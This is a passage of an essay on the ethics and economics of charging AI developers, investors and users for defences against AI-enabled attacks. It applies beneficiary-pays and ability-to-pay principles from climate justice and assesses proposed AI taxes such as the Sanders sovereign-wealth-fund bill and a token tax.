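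Atkins, in *Have You Benefitted from Carbon Emissions?* (2018), limits this broad version. A builder who gets plenty of work after a hurricane doesn't owe his neighbours compensation for their houses, because the benefit must come from someone's actions. A volunteer whose candidate wins an election owes the losing side nothing either, because both sides agreed to compete. Atkins concludes that people have a duty if they benefit, even involuntarily, from actions that harm others or put them at risk without their consent. Including risk matters for AI because a hospital pays for most of its defences before anyone attacks it.

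To show that the duty doesn't depend on wrongdoing, Atkins changes Butt's story so that the farmer diverts the river by accident. He thinks the lucky farmer should still be the one who pays. This version is less convincing than Butt's because, without a wrongdoer, the extra water looks a lot like good weather, and it wouldn't be outrageous for the two surviving farmers to share the cost. *The Normative Implications of Benefiting from Injustice* (2014) argues that even when the gains come from wrongdoing, an innocent beneficiary has a strong duty to give them up only if other factors are present.

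Neither Butt nor Atkins gives a formula, but the obvious one divides the cost in proportion to gains. If defence costs $C$ and party *i* has gained $b_i$, it owes

$$o_i = C \times \frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}$$

If total gains are at least $C$, the cap doesn't reduce anyone's payment. If they are smaller, it reduces everyone's payment and part of the cost goes unpaid, as when the neighbour's new sea view was worth £4,000 and clearing the mud cost £9,000.

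### Gains that nobody chose

Defenders of the principle sometimes say that beneficiaries owe something because they accepted the gain or failed to give it up. Mintz-Woo reports two replies. Meyer and Roser object that people living now had no say in whether they received the benefits of past emissions. García-Portela adds that it can be unreasonable to expect people to refuse or surrender benefits that are very large or pervade their lives.

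Most of the obvious gains from AI go to people who chose to seek them, such as a law firm that buys subscriptions or a venture capitalist who invests. But a patient whose hospital reads scans faster with AI didn't ask for that, and a teacher may not know that her pension fund owns shares in a chipmaker. The cap ensures that neither ends up worse off overall, but the patient could still face a charge she can't afford, because she may value the earlier diagnosis at thousands of pounds and not have that much money. Butt notes that the law is very reluctant to charge people for benefits in kind that they never asked for. A sensible policy would follow the law here and charge mainly for gains in money, though this would leave out much of what consumers get from AI.

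### Tracing the gains

Mintz-Woo thinks the most fundamental problem for the principle is tracing who benefits. An oil company's profits go to shareholders, many of whom own tiny stakes through index funds. The company also pays its janitor, who spends the wages at a shop, so the shopkeeper benefits too. None of them keep this money separate from their other money. Page concluded that all existing wealth is "to some extent tainted" by the activities behind climate change, which could be taken as a reason to abandon the principle.

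According to Mintz-Woo, Atkins accepts the conclusion and proposes treating everyone in industrialised countries as a direct or indirect beneficiary. Mintz-Woo answers that people in those countries are also direct or indirect polluters. If everyone in both groups has to pay, it is unclear why anyone should prefer the beneficiary pays principle to the polluter pays principle.

Gains from AI are easier to trace, at least as far as the first sale, because they are only a few years old and the accounts of developers and chipmakers record a good part of them. After the first sale, tracing becomes difficult again. Suppose every accountancy firm in a city starts using AI in the same year, and competition forces them all to cut their fees until they earn only what they earned before. The savings go to their clients, but any firm that then gave up AI would go out of business, so it is unclear whether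 the firms have benefited.

Barry and Kirby discuss a similar puzzle. Some white-owned businesses in South Africa said they would have done better without apartheid, yet it seems right to count them among those that profited from it. Barry and Kirby suggest that causing someone to be in a good state can count as benefiting them, even if they would otherwise have been in a better one. By that test the accountants are beneficiaries. But the cap requires an amount, and it is hard to see how to calculate one without comparing the accountants' position with some alternative.

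### Gaps in the polluter pays principle

Many climate philosophers adopted the beneficiary pays principle to avoid two objections to making polluters pay, but García-Portela doubts that this works. The first objection is that polluters shouldn't have to pay for a particular flood if scientists can't show that emissions caused it. But in that case, scientists can't show that someone's wealth and the flood have a common origin either, so the objection also applies to making beneficiaries pay. The second is that it's unfair to charge polluters who were excusably ignorant of the harm. This is unfair partly because they never expected the bill, and someone who has innocently built a life around a gain may be just as unprepared.

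Ignorance matters little for AI because developers and investors have had plenty of warning. Causation matters more, since a hospital would still have to show that AI, rather than ordinary crime, caused its extra security spending. But it would not have to show how much each developer contributed to that spending, because the beneficiary pays principle divides the cost according to how much each party gains. This is a real advantage in the case of AI, because so little is known about those contributions.

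Huseby, in *Should the beneficiaries pay?* (2015), rejects the principle both for climate change and in general. Heyward argues that it is redundant if it only supplements or limits the other two principles, but might have a role as an independent one. It could have that role for open-weight and foreign models. Suppose an American retailer downloads Alibaba's Qwen, runs it on its own computers and saves a large sum in subscription fees. Alibaba may earn nothing from the download, and an American court might not be able to make it pay anyway. Of the three principles, only beneficiary-pays would single out the retailer, which has gained, has American assets and has not made anyone less safe.

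### Companies that sell remedies

A company that sells protection against AI-enabled attacks also gains from them. In *What do climate change winners owe, and to whom?*, Mintz-Woo and Leroux (2021) warn against taking away gains of this kind. If someone invents a cheap way to keep people cool in a hotter world, the standard beneficiary pays principle would make the inventor give up all the profit, which would remove the financial incentive for similar inventions.

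They split a winner's gain in two. Let $\pi(a, C)$ be what a company earns by doing $a$ in the old climate $C$, and let $a'$ and $C'$ be its new course of action and the new climate. Then

$$\pi(a',C') - \pi(a,C) = [\pi(a,C') - \pi(a,C)] + [\pi(a',C') - \pi(a,C')]$$

The first bracket is the passive gain, which the company would have made without changing anything, as when a heatwave raises an air-conditioner maker's profits. The second is the active gain, which the company makes by responding to the change. Mintz-Woo and Leroux would let companies keep only the active gain, partly because the companies earned it and partly because they would not have made the effort if they couldn't keep it.

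A hypothetical security company earned 10 a year before AI tools could find software flaws. It would now earn 25 from the same product because its customers are frightened, but it has developed a tool that repairs flaws automatically and earns 40 instead. Its passive gain is 15 (25 minus 10), and its active gain is also 15 (40 minus 25). A charge on the passive gain would not have stopped it from developing the tool. However, the company never actually earned the 25, so a tax office would have to guess that figure. Mintz-Woo and Leroux suggest treating extra sales of an existing product as passive, and new products or new markets as active, which is crude but workable.

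They also think that passive winners should pay the polluters, provided the polluters have already compensated everyone they harmed. Since an emitter has to pay for its bad effects on others, they argue, it should also be rewarded for its good ones. On this view, a frontier firm that had fully covered the hospitals' extra costs could ask traditional security companies for their windfall. Until then, the windfall should go to the hospitals.

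Frontier firms increasingly sell tools to defend against dangers they helped create. Letting them keep the profits means they gain from those dangers, but taking all the profits would give them less reason to build good tools. It would be better to charge them separately for their contribution to the danger and let them keep what the tools earn. How much a charge on profits weakens the incentive also depends on its size. A security company that had to give up a tenth of its gain would probably carry on much as before.

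### How the gains from AI divide

| Who gains | How | Difficulty in charging them |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Sales, subscriptions and a rising company value | They may already be paying for the same cost as polluters |
| Chip and cloud suppliers | Sales to developers and to people who run open-weight models | They are a step further from the harm |
| Investors | Dividends and higher share prices | Some have already sold and left |
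| Security vendors | More demand for protection | A heavy charge discourages remedies |
| Business users | Cheaper or better work | Competition may pass the gain to their customers |
| Consumers | Answers, translations and other help, often free | The gain is rarely in money |

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators captured only about 2% of the value that new technology created in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Consumers got most of the rest, largely through lower prices.

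An early estimate for generative AI also suggests that users gain more than the firms do. In 2025 the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson used Americans' answers about how much money they would want for giving up these tools for a month. They calculated that the tools were worth about $97 billion to users in 2024, beyond what they paid. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google together had roughly $7 billion of American revenue from generative AI that year. Both figures are imperfect, because people's valuations of free services are unreliable and revenue overstates the firms' gain by including costs. The comparison also leaves out chipmakers and much of the gain to businesses, and the industry has grown enormously since. Using share prices to measure the firms' gain would increase their portion, because share prices include the future profits investors expect, but users' future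 gains would then have to count too.

If innovators capture 2% of the gains and defence costs 100, under the broad version of the beneficiary pays principle they owe 2 between them and users owe 98. Under the polluter pays principle, two frontier firms each owed 20. Even if AI firms keep ten times the share of the gains that earlier innovators kept, they would owe 20 in total, shared with their suppliers and investors. The broad version may therefore not justify a large charge on a few frontier firms.

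Some of those users are the hospitals and banks that need defending. Atkins considers a parallel case, in which Liberian villagers get clean water from technology that industrialisation made possible, while a rich Californian gets heatstroke. It would be absurd for the villagers to compensate the Californian, so he suggests that only people who gained more than they lost should pay those who lost more than they gained. Under that rule, a bank that saves more through AI than it spends on extra security would have to contribute, and a small clinic that spends more than it saves would receive money.

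Collecting from hundreds of millions of users individually is impractical, and a charge that developers passed on in higher prices would miss people who download a model for free. A government could instead pay for defence out of general taxation, on the grounds that nearly everyone gains something. General taxes don't match people's gains from AI very closely, but anyone whose extra tax is smaller than their gain has no complaint.

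The broad version also gives little support to the claim that frontier firms should cover other developers' unpaid shares. Caney objects to charging living beneficiaries for the gains of dead ones, and he raises a similar objection about polluters. Atkins argues that even if Caney is right, the living still owe their own shares. This is the same modest claim as before, but based on gains rather than contributions.

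Butt's version is more promising for the stronger claim, because he wants beneficiaries to pay when wrongdoers don't. But it would apply to a frontier firm only if the firm gained from what the missing developers did, and a rival's free model mostly takes customers away from it. Cloud companies that rent out computers to run the free model do gain, as do the businesses that use it. If releasing the model was unjust, these companies and businesses would owe the unpaid shares under Butt's argument.

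### Books, code and conversations

Under the narrow version, frontier firms could owe far more than 2% if their own gains were unjust. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *Sharing the Algorithm* (2025), argue that developers built generative AI by using millions of copyrighted works without permission, along with other data such as people's conversations, faces and voices. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* (2026), they say the models would be "worthless" without this data, so the public is entitled to a share of the profits.

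Suppose that using the works without permission wronged their authors, which many developers deny. A firm that did so then owes compensation as a wrongdoer, whether or not it gained. The innocent beneficiaries in Butt's sense are the investors, the chip suppliers and everyone who uses the models, so calling the gains unjust does not exempt users from the principle.

It is also unclear how much of the gain is unjust. The models would be worthless without data, but also without chips, electricity or engineers, and the suppliers of these can't all claim the whole profit. Barry and Kirby describe how Butt sets the baseline, by comparing the actual world with one where all the dealings between the parties were just and consensual. If a firm earned 100 from a model and would have paid 15 in licence fees in that fairer world, its unjust gain is 15. The gain would be much larger if many authors would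 have refused to license their work at any price and the model would have been poor without it. Nobody has a good estimate of the fees or of the effect of such refusals.

The general public has a weaker claim than authors do. Novelists also learn from other people's books and conversations, and they don't owe the public a share of their royalties. Bearer-Friend and Polcz could answer that no novelist has absorbed so much of this material, or threatened to put so many of the people who produced it out of work. The threat of unemployment is serious, but it is a reason to help people who lose their jobs, and it would be just as serious if developers had asked permission.

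The argument applies to open-weight and foreign developers as well as frontier firms, because they also trained their models on other people's work. Developers differ in how much they have earned from that work, and one that gives its models away may have earned very little.

### The Sanders bill

On 18 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which put Bearer-Friend and Polcz's idea into a bill. Once its annual AI sales reached $200 million, a company would pay a one-time tax of 50% of its shares to a public fund, which Sanders's summary values at $7 trillion. Each year the fund would spend 5% of its value, initially enough for more than $1,000 per person, on direct payments and on areas such as health care, education and housing. The summary's justification is that AI wealth is "directly built on our collective human output".

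The bill covers data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics as well as models. *Axios' Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* treats this breadth as a practical problem, because the government would end up owning half of the AI business of companies from Amazon to Nvidia. The beneficiary pays principle supports the breadth, because chipmakers and cloud companies have gained a great deal from AI and a tax on model developers alone would miss them. Users would still pay nothing directly, although they probably receive most of the gains.

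Axios also asks whether the tax would hurt ordinary people whose pension funds own the shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect shareholders to bear most of the tax and consider them best able to pay. Under the beneficiary pays principle, savers who have made money from AI should contribute like anyone else, but the tax fits late buyers poorly. If an early investor paid 10 for a stake and sold it to a pension fund last month for 100, the fund has gained nothing yet. The tax would cost the fund about 50, exceeding the cap, while the early investor, who gained most, would keep a profit of 90. A tax on profits when investors sell their shares would follow the principle more closely.

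The size of the tax isn't tied to any particular cost either. In Butt's account, beneficiaries give up their gains to compensate victims, so they can stop once the victims have recovered their losses. A 50% tax makes more sense if the public already owns half of what AI produces, but the argument about training data doesn't establish a share of that size.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Sanders that he agreed in principle with some public ownership, but not 50%. Bearer-Friend and Polcz report that Altman and President Trump soon indicated that the administration was working on a voluntary arrangement instead, and they fear that companies would use such a deal to secure lighter regulation. A voluntary arrangement would also be an odd way to settle a debt, because it would let the companies decide how much they owe.

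### Paying for defence with a debt to authors

Sanders's summary does not set aside any money for defending hospitals or screening DNA orders. The four main harms that Bearer-Friend and Polcz want their tax to address are the unauthorised use of people's work, lost jobs, discrimination and the concentration of wealth, and they do not include cyberattacks or biological weapons. A legislature could add defence against these threats to the fund's uses, but it is unclear whether a debt to authors or the public could justify that.

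In *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem* (2017), Göran Duus-Otterström calls the beneficiary pays principle "source sensitive", meaning that the beneficiary's gain and the victim's loss must come from the same source, typically a wrongful act. Someone who gains from a burglary in Leeds has no special duty to the victim of a burglary in York. If the wrongful act was using books without permission, the victims are the books' authors, not a hospital that has to patch its network.

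A model would have been just as dangerous if its developer had paid every programmer generously for the training code. The lack of permission therefore explains why the programmers have a claim, but it has nothing to do with the hospital's costs. This answers a defender of the tax who might say that the source is the same because the model learns to attack software from that code. The hospital can instead use the broad version of the principle, arguing that developers gained by selling capable models and that this put the hospital at risk, whether or not the programmers have a claim.

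Another option is to drop the requirement of a common source. García-Portela describes a version in which people give up tainted gains to society's general funds, which the government can then use against any injustice or undeserved harm. She argues that this can't be a principle of climate justice, because nothing directs the money to climate change. The same objection applies to AI, because a government could spend the money on securing hospitals but would have equally good grounds for spending it on malaria.

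Whether money owed by AI firms can fund defence depends on who is owed it. If the firms owe the public, the public can spend the money on whatever it likes through its elected representatives, including defence, although the debt doesn't determine how much defence the firms should pay for. But unpaid licence fees are owed to authors. A government that collected the 15 in fees and spent it on DNA screening would be using the authors' money without their permission, which is what they complained AI firms had done with their work.

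Programmers like the volunteers who maintain curl have claims under both the beneficiary-pays and polluter-pays principles. AI developers almost certainly trained their models on curl's code, and people then used the models to send the volunteers more bug reports than they could handle. A grant for maintaining curl might partly meet both claims, but it would do nothing for a novelist whose books were used to train the same model.

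## The ability to pay principle and whether it reaches firms

A government that charges polluters has to work out who contributed to the danger, and one that charges beneficiaries has to trace their gains. The ability to pay principle requires neither, because it charges whoever can best afford to pay. Frontier firms seem to qualify, since investors value some of them at hundreds of billions of dollars, but so do many other rich companies and people, most of whom have no part in making AI.

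### Proportional, progressive and threshold versions

Shue's statement of the ability to pay principle is that, among parties who are all "bound to contribute to some common endeavour", those with the most resources should normally contribute the most. On this wording, the principle only divides a bill among parties who already have to pay it. It takes a separate argument to establish who those parties are and why the endeavour is worth paying for.

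Contributing "the most" can mean several things. Under a proportional version, everyone gives up the same fraction of what they have, so the rich pay more in total. Under a progressive version, the fraction itself rises with wealth. Under a threshold version, nobody pays out of the minimum they need, and people share the cost according to what they have above it. If party *i* has resources $w_i$, the cost is $C$ and the minimum is $m$, simple formulas for what it owes under the three versions are

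$$\frac{C\,w_i}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad \frac{C\,w_i^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}, \qquad \frac{C\,\max(w_i-m,\,0)}{\sum_j \max(w_j-m,\,0)}$$

The middle formula is the steepest progression Shue describes, in which a party with twice the resources pays at twice the rate. Shue imagines parties with 90, 30 and 9 units, where a unit is $100 of annual income and the poorest party needs $750 to survive. A flat rate of one third would raise 43 units. The table shows how each formula would divide that sum.

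| Version | Party with 90 pays | Party with 30 pays | Party with 9 pays | Poorest party has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 30 | 10 | 3 | $600 |
| Progressive | 38.4 | 4.3 | 0.4 | about $860 |
| Threshold | 33.3 | 9.1 | 0.6 | about $840 |

Shue rejects the proportional version because it leaves the poorest party without enough to live on. Only the threshold version prevents this in every case. If the poorest party had started with 7.6 units, the progressive formula would still have taken about a quarter of a unit and left it with too little. For AI, the poorest party might be a rural clinic that can barely staff its wards. Shue also argues that people without enough shouldn't bear even the cost of their own cooperation, so on this view somebody else should pay for the clinic's patches.

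Critics say progressive rates discourage people from earning more. Shue replies that people need some incentive to produce, but not an unlimited one, and that more production isn't always desirable. Those who think frontier firms are already moving too fast would agree with the second point. But Shue accepts that a serious loss of incentive can justify a gentler rate, which is why the principle includes the word "normally".

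Moellendorf (2020), in *Responsibility for Increasing Mitigation Ambition*, applies the ability to pay principle to countries and measures their ability to pay by human development, which the United Nations scores from life expectancy, schooling and income. He wants to protect poor countries' freedom to escape poverty. Between 1990 and 2015, China's score rose from 0.499 to 0.738 while its electricity use per person rose eightfold. Charging countries for their emissions since 1990 would penalise that kind of progress. Moellendorf's measure cannot rank firms, however, because life expectancy and schooling do not apply to them.

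### Paying without tracing causes

The ability to pay principle is useful where causes are hard to trace. In *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, Caney (2010) points out that a government using it to fund sea walls needs to know only what protection people need and who is most advantaged. He cites an estimate that the sea will rise by nearly two metres in Bangladesh by 2100, with only 70 centimetres due to human-caused climate change. A polluter could refuse to pay for protection against the rest, even though people there need protection from the whole rise.

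Hospitals are in a similar position. The same security patch keeps out criminals whether or not they use AI, and under the ability to pay principle nobody has to work out how much of its cost is due to AI.

Some causal questions remain even under the ability to pay principle. Caney notes that even if the rich must pay to reduce emissions, they need to know which activities cause warming. Likewise, a government would have to know which models need better safeguards before it could sensibly pay for them, though it could buy patches without knowing whose models attackers use.

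### Being able to pay and owing the money

The millionaire in the muddy lane can say that he has £9,000 but didn't fell the trees, and his ability to pay doesn't explain why he should.

Caney, who uses the principle only for costs that polluters can't fairly cover, replies that somebody blameless will bear those costs whatever happens. If the rich don't pay, either the poor pay or nobody acts and the victims suffer the damage. The rich have the least to complain about of these groups, because they can pay without giving up anything important. Caney also compares them to a diner whose neighbour at the table falls seriously ill. The diner didn't cause the illness but ought to help, as long as helping isn't too demanding.

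This reply is convincing when no contributor can pay. It is weaker if the tree-feller has £9,000, because charging her is then a fourth option. Several AI developers that contributed to the need for defence have plenty of money, so it would be odd to charge a rich stranger for their share of the bill before charging them.

McLaughlin (2019), in *Climate Change Burden Sharing*, reports Duus-Otterström's worry that the ability-to-pay principle relies on duties to improve the lives of people anywhere in the world, which many people reject. That worry matters less within one country, where most voters already accept that richer taxpayers should help fund hospitals they may never visit, and securing those hospitals' networks is a small addition. It matters more if a Kenyan hospital asks Californian shareholders for money.

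### Wealth as a stand-in for responsibility

Under a pure ability to pay principle, a reckless start-up with no money owes nothing for releasing a dangerous model, while a careful and profitable competitor pays. This seems unfair and gives careless developers no reason to change.

Caney tries to meet the objection by considering how people acquired their wealth. Suppose two people are equally rich, but one got rich in a way that endangered the climate and the other didn't. Both can argue that taxing them would slow economic growth or restrict their liberty, but only the second can add that she acquired her wealth fairly, so Caney would ask less of her. He extends the rule to all unjustly acquired wealth, including fortunes from slavery or stolen land, because its owners can't claim to have acquired it fairly either.

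Under Caney's amendment, people whose wealth came from injustice should pay more, whether or not that injustice is connected to the harm in question. The founder of an AI firm that left hospitals to pay for its risks might therefore owe more than an equally rich furniture maker. But she would owe no more than an equally rich person whose family fortune came from stolen land, even if that person had no connection to AI. Caney also gives no formula for how much more the unjustly rich should pay.

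For climate change, McLaughlin thinks ability to pay can serve as a proxy for historical responsibility. This is plausible because many rich countries got rich by burning coal and oil. Shue treats contribution, benefit and ability to pay as separate grounds for charging a country in *Share Benefits and Burdens Equitably*, but the industrial countries qualify on all three. In AI, the three grounds apply to different parties. Most of the world's rich companies and people made their money before anyone could buy access to a frontier model, so their wealth is not evidence that they contributed to AI harms such as making hospitals less safe.

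### More urgent causes

Suppose a rich company could spend a million dollars on either hospital networks or mosquito nets, and the nets would save more lives. If the company had helped make the hospitals less safe, the hospitals could say that it owed them the money and that a gift to malaria patients wouldn't settle the debt. They can't say this under the ability to pay principle, because the company's wealth is an equally good reason for it to give to malaria patients.

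The best reply is that a legislature should choose the causes first and use the principle only to divide the cost, as Shue's wording suggests. It would have to justify spending on each cause by what the spending achieves, not by how much the payers can afford. Patching widely used software would probably rank high on that test, while extra fraud checks for wealthy bank customers might rank low.

The objection also affects what counts as payment. In June 2026 Anthropic announced $200 million for research on AI's economic effects and a $150 million fellowship programme (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*). Neither secures a hospital, so neither reduces what Anthropic might owe as a polluter. But both seem to count, along with its ordinary taxes, if we ask whether Anthropic contributes enough for a company with its resources.

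### One burden or all of them

Caney's *Distributive Justice and Climate Change* (2018) uses "isolationism" for the view that a single burden should be divided by its own principle, without considering anything else. Under moderate integrationism, that principle still applies, but other considerations can modify the result. A speeding fine might normally rise with the driver's speed, for example, but a court could reduce it for someone with a medical emergency. Caney prefers strong integrationism, under which the burden has no principle of its own. Instead, a general theory of justice governs each person's overall share of benefits and burdens, including the cost of climate change.

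Ability to pay fits badly with isolationism. People usually defend it by saying that a pound matters less to someone who has many, or that society should be more equal. As Caney points out, both reasons apply to every other burden. If they justify charging the rich more for sea walls, they also justify charging them more for schools and roads. So a rich party has no fixed fair share of climate costs, because its share depends on what else it is paying for.

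One might defend isolation with the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that different goods should be distributed by different rules, so that medical care, for instance, should go to those who need it. Caney answers that climate costs arise in too many of these areas, since hospitals and schools both use energy. The same is true of AI defence, which is a health cost when a hospital buys it and a banking cost when a bank does.

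Others defend isolation because negotiators may never agree on a complete theory of justice. Caney replies that this is a reason for separate negotiations, not separate principles, and that linking issues can help. Governments agreed to protect the ozone layer after they brought money and replacement technology into the talks.

McLaughlin rejects both isolation and Caney's alternative. He thinks Caney shows that theories of distributive justice deal with people's overall holdings, but not that such a theory must settle every question about sharing a burden. This leaves room for a separate rule for AI defence, but that rule would need a reason for singling out AI, and wealth alone isn't one.

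### Whether a company can be rich in the relevant sense

Caney says that duties based on ability to pay fall on "any body that can possess wealth", including corporations. This is sensible for collecting money, because a corporation has a bank account and tax authorities can locate it.

The ability-to-pay principle charges the rich more because losing money hurts them less. John Stuart Mill thought that fair taxes should demand an equal sacrifice from each person. A company doesn't feel hardship, but the people behind it do, and a richer company can have poorer owners. If a million pensioners own a company worth $1 billion, and one billionaire owns a company worth $100 million, a charge that rises with a company's value will fall mainly on the pensioners.

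Economists call the question of who ends up poorer because of a charge its incidence. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes the taxpayer, whom the law makes liable, from the remitter, who hands over the money, and from whoever bears the cost once prices, wages and contracts have adjusted. In a simple competitive market, the part of a small charge that customers bear is

$$\frac{\varepsilon_s}{\varepsilon_s+\varepsilon_d}$$

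Here $\varepsilon_s$ is the percentage by which sellers increase supply when the price rises by 1%, and $\varepsilon_d$ is the percentage by which customers reduce their purchases.

Suppose a government charges developers $1 for each of 100 subscriptions, and $\varepsilon_s$ is 3. If customers have few alternatives and $\varepsilon_d$ is 1, they pay $75 of the $100 through higher prices. If they can easily switch to a free open-weight model and $\varepsilon_d$ is 9, they pay only $25. The developers bear the other $75, of which shareholders might lose $60 and employees $15 through smaller pay rises. The AI market is not this simple, since a few firms dominate it, but a legislature that chooses who sends in the tax still cannot decide who bears it.

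The customers in this example include students and hospitals as well as banks, and each pays the same increase per subscription. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, an American research group, makes this objection in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), predicting that companies would pass a special AI tax on to consumers and calling such a tax regressive. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* replies that higher prices can be useful because they discourage a harmful activity. That is a good answer if the tax is meant to change behaviour, but not if it is meant to charge those who can best afford it.

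A one-off charge for past releases would fall more heavily on owners, because it doesn't raise the cost of serving customers. But those owners differ widely in their ability to pay, from billionaire founders to teachers who own shares through their pensions.

### Revenue, profit, cash and market value

If a legislature ranks companies by ability to pay anyway, its choice of measure makes a large difference. In late May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, more than OpenAI for the first time (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI*, 2026). For the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic expected revenue of $10.9 billion (Fortune, 2026) and its first quarterly operating profit, of $559 million (Futurum Group, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, 2026).

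The table compares Anthropic's projections with average 2025 quarters for OpenAI, Google's parent company Alphabet, and UPS, a delivery company that doesn't develop frontier models.

| | Quarterly revenue | Quarterly operating profit | Market value or valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | about $101 billion | about $32 billion | about $4 trillion (January 2026) |
| UPS | about $22 billion | about $2 billion | about $85 billion (end of 2025) |
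| Anthropic | $10.9 billion | $0.56 billion | $965 billion (May 2026) |
| OpenAI | about $3 billion | loss | about $850 billion (March 2026) |

UPS ranks second by revenue or profit but last by market value, at less than a tenth of Anthropic's valuation. The figures come from different dates, and older ones understate both AI start-ups because they have been growing so fast, but the gap is too large to be explained by this. If Alphabet and Anthropic alone shared a bill of 100, Anthropic would owe about 19 if the bill were split by market value, 10 if by revenue and 2 if by operating profit.

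None of these measures is a good guide to ability to pay. Revenue ignores costs, so a supermarket with tiny margins looks richer than a law firm whose partners are millionaires. Revenue also depends on accounting methods. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* says that Anthropic is understood to report some sales through cloud companies in full, while OpenAI reports certain cloud sales after deducting the partner's share. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, the first method shows revenue of $100 and the second shows $80, though the developer keeps $80 either way. A 3% charge on revenue would cost the developer $3 under the first method and $2.40 under the second.

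Profit is closer to what a firm can spare, but a firm can reduce it by spending everything on computing power for its next model. It would be strange to excuse a developer from paying for defence because it had spent the money on a more capable model. Cash is also a misleading measure of ability to pay. Anthropic's May funding round raised $65 billion, which made it much more able to pay a large bill that month, but the money came from investors, not customers.

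A firm's market value includes profits that investors expect but the firm hasn't earned. The firm can't spend those profits, but it can sell new shares, or hand them over as the Sanders bill would require. Either way, existing shareholders own a smaller part of the company. Market value therefore mostly measures the owners' wealth, which suggests charging the owners directly.

### General taxation

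If the ability-to-pay principle is applied to people rather than firms, a stake in an AI firm counts the same as any other wealth. The Federal Reserve put the wealth of American households above $160 trillion in 2025. If those households paid a defence bill in proportion to their wealth, Anthropic's owners would together owe less than 1% of it for their $965 billion stake, even if all of them were American. Under a progressive rate, the firm's founders would pay much more, but equally rich owners of supermarkets and office buildings would pay the same amount as them.

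The ability to pay principle doesn't support a special charge on a few frontier firms well. It supports paying for hospital security out of general taxation, to which developers and their owners would contribute like other taxpayers. This would also solve the problem of how to charge open-weight and foreign developers, because a government wouldn't need to collect from any particular developer.

But not every general tax follows the principle. Bloomberg Government cites a Congressional Budget Office forecast that the United States will collect $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes in 2026, against $404 billion in corporate taxes. Payroll taxes fall on wages, including low ones. Several economists and tax experts it interviewed prefer taxes on consumption, which take a larger share of a poor family's income because poor families spend more of what they earn. Lee Lockwood, an economist at the University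 of Virginia, notes that exceptions for some income brackets could make such taxes progressive, but doubts that they are politically viable. To follow the principle, a government would have to raise the extra money from taxes on high incomes, large estates or investment gains.

A government could also borrow to pay for AI defence. McLaughlin discusses the argument that future people will probably be richer, so ability to pay favours passing some climate costs on to them. If AI makes the next generation much wealthier, the argument should apply to AI defence too. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner objects that taking money from people who have no say resembles extortion. A more practical objection for AI is that a software patch may be obsolete in two years, while a sea wall may last for decades, so later taxpayers would be repaying loans for protection they never had.

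### Amodei's 3% tax and the token-tax bill

The AI taxes under discussion in the United States mostly rest on principles other than ability to pay. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that the federal government could take 3% of the revenue from the use of AI models and redistribute it. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that Amodei called this a reasonable solution, though not in his own economic interest.

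A tax on revenue poorly reflects a firm's ability to pay. If a 3% tax applied to all of Anthropic's revenue, the company would owe $327 million on its projected second-quarter revenue, more than half of its operating profit for the quarter. It would have owed $144 million on first-quarter revenue of $4.8 billion, when it had not yet made a quarterly operating profit. The same tax would take less than a tenth of operating profit from a company with Alphabet's margins.

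Amodei's stated reasons are also not mainly about wealth. Huamani reports that Amodei wrote in a June 2026 essay that the challenge would be "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits", which is closest to the broad version of the beneficiary-pays principle. He also wants to support people who lose work because of AI. This comes closer to the polluter-pays principle, since the firms' products would have contributed to the loss. He mentions two ways to fund a basic income if demand for labour falls permanently. One is a tax on "relevant companies", which makes sense if those companies caused the problem or gained from it. The other is a higher tax on capital gains, which fits the ability-to-pay principle better because it would also reach investors who made their money outside AI.

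Three Democratic members of the House of Representatives, Sara Jacobs, Greg Casar and Valerie Foushee, proposed the token-tax bill in the summer of 2026. Tokens are the small pieces of data, such as words, that a model processes. Large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliated companies, whichever was higher. These rates would apply while unemployment was 5% or lower and would rise automatically as unemployment rose above that level. The money would create jobs in areas such as housing construction, infrastructure and care for children and the elderly.

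Jacobs argued that if AI profits from human work, "workers deserve job security and a share of those profits". The claim to a share of the profits is a beneficiary-pays argument. The rising rate looks more like polluter-pays, because companies would pay more as the harm grew, but it is a crude version because a recession unrelated to AI would also raise the rate. Ability to pay plays little part, and a company's rate might even rise in a recession, just as its customers were spending less.

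Tokens are a poor measure of danger as well as of wealth, because a nurse summarising notes may use as many as a criminal planning a break-in. They may also be hard to count. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who leads the American Action Forum, a research group, told Bloomberg Government that it is difficult even to define a token when companies can divide and rearrange data in endless ways.

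## Combining the principles and covering unpaid shares

When a government can charge only some of the contributors, hospitals and other defenders pay the remaining shares. The government could cover those shares by charging the firms it can reach more than their own shares, or by using a second principle to charge other parties. Either way, someone pays a share that another developer owes, and that needs a justification.

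In an invented example, defending a country against attacks that AI has made more likely costs 1,000. A, B and C are domestic frontier firms, D is an open-weight developer with no assets, and E is a foreign developer out of the government's reach. F is a furniture maker with no connection to AI.

| | Contribution to the need for defence | Gain from AI | Profit within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 900 | 0 |
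| B | 20% | 500 | 4,000 |
| C | 10% | 200 | 1,000 |
| D | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| E | 25% | 400 | 0 |
| F | 0% | 0 | 15,000 |
| Users | 0% | 8,000 | not counted |

A has no profit because it spends everything it earns on training its next model. Most of B's profit comes from other businesses.

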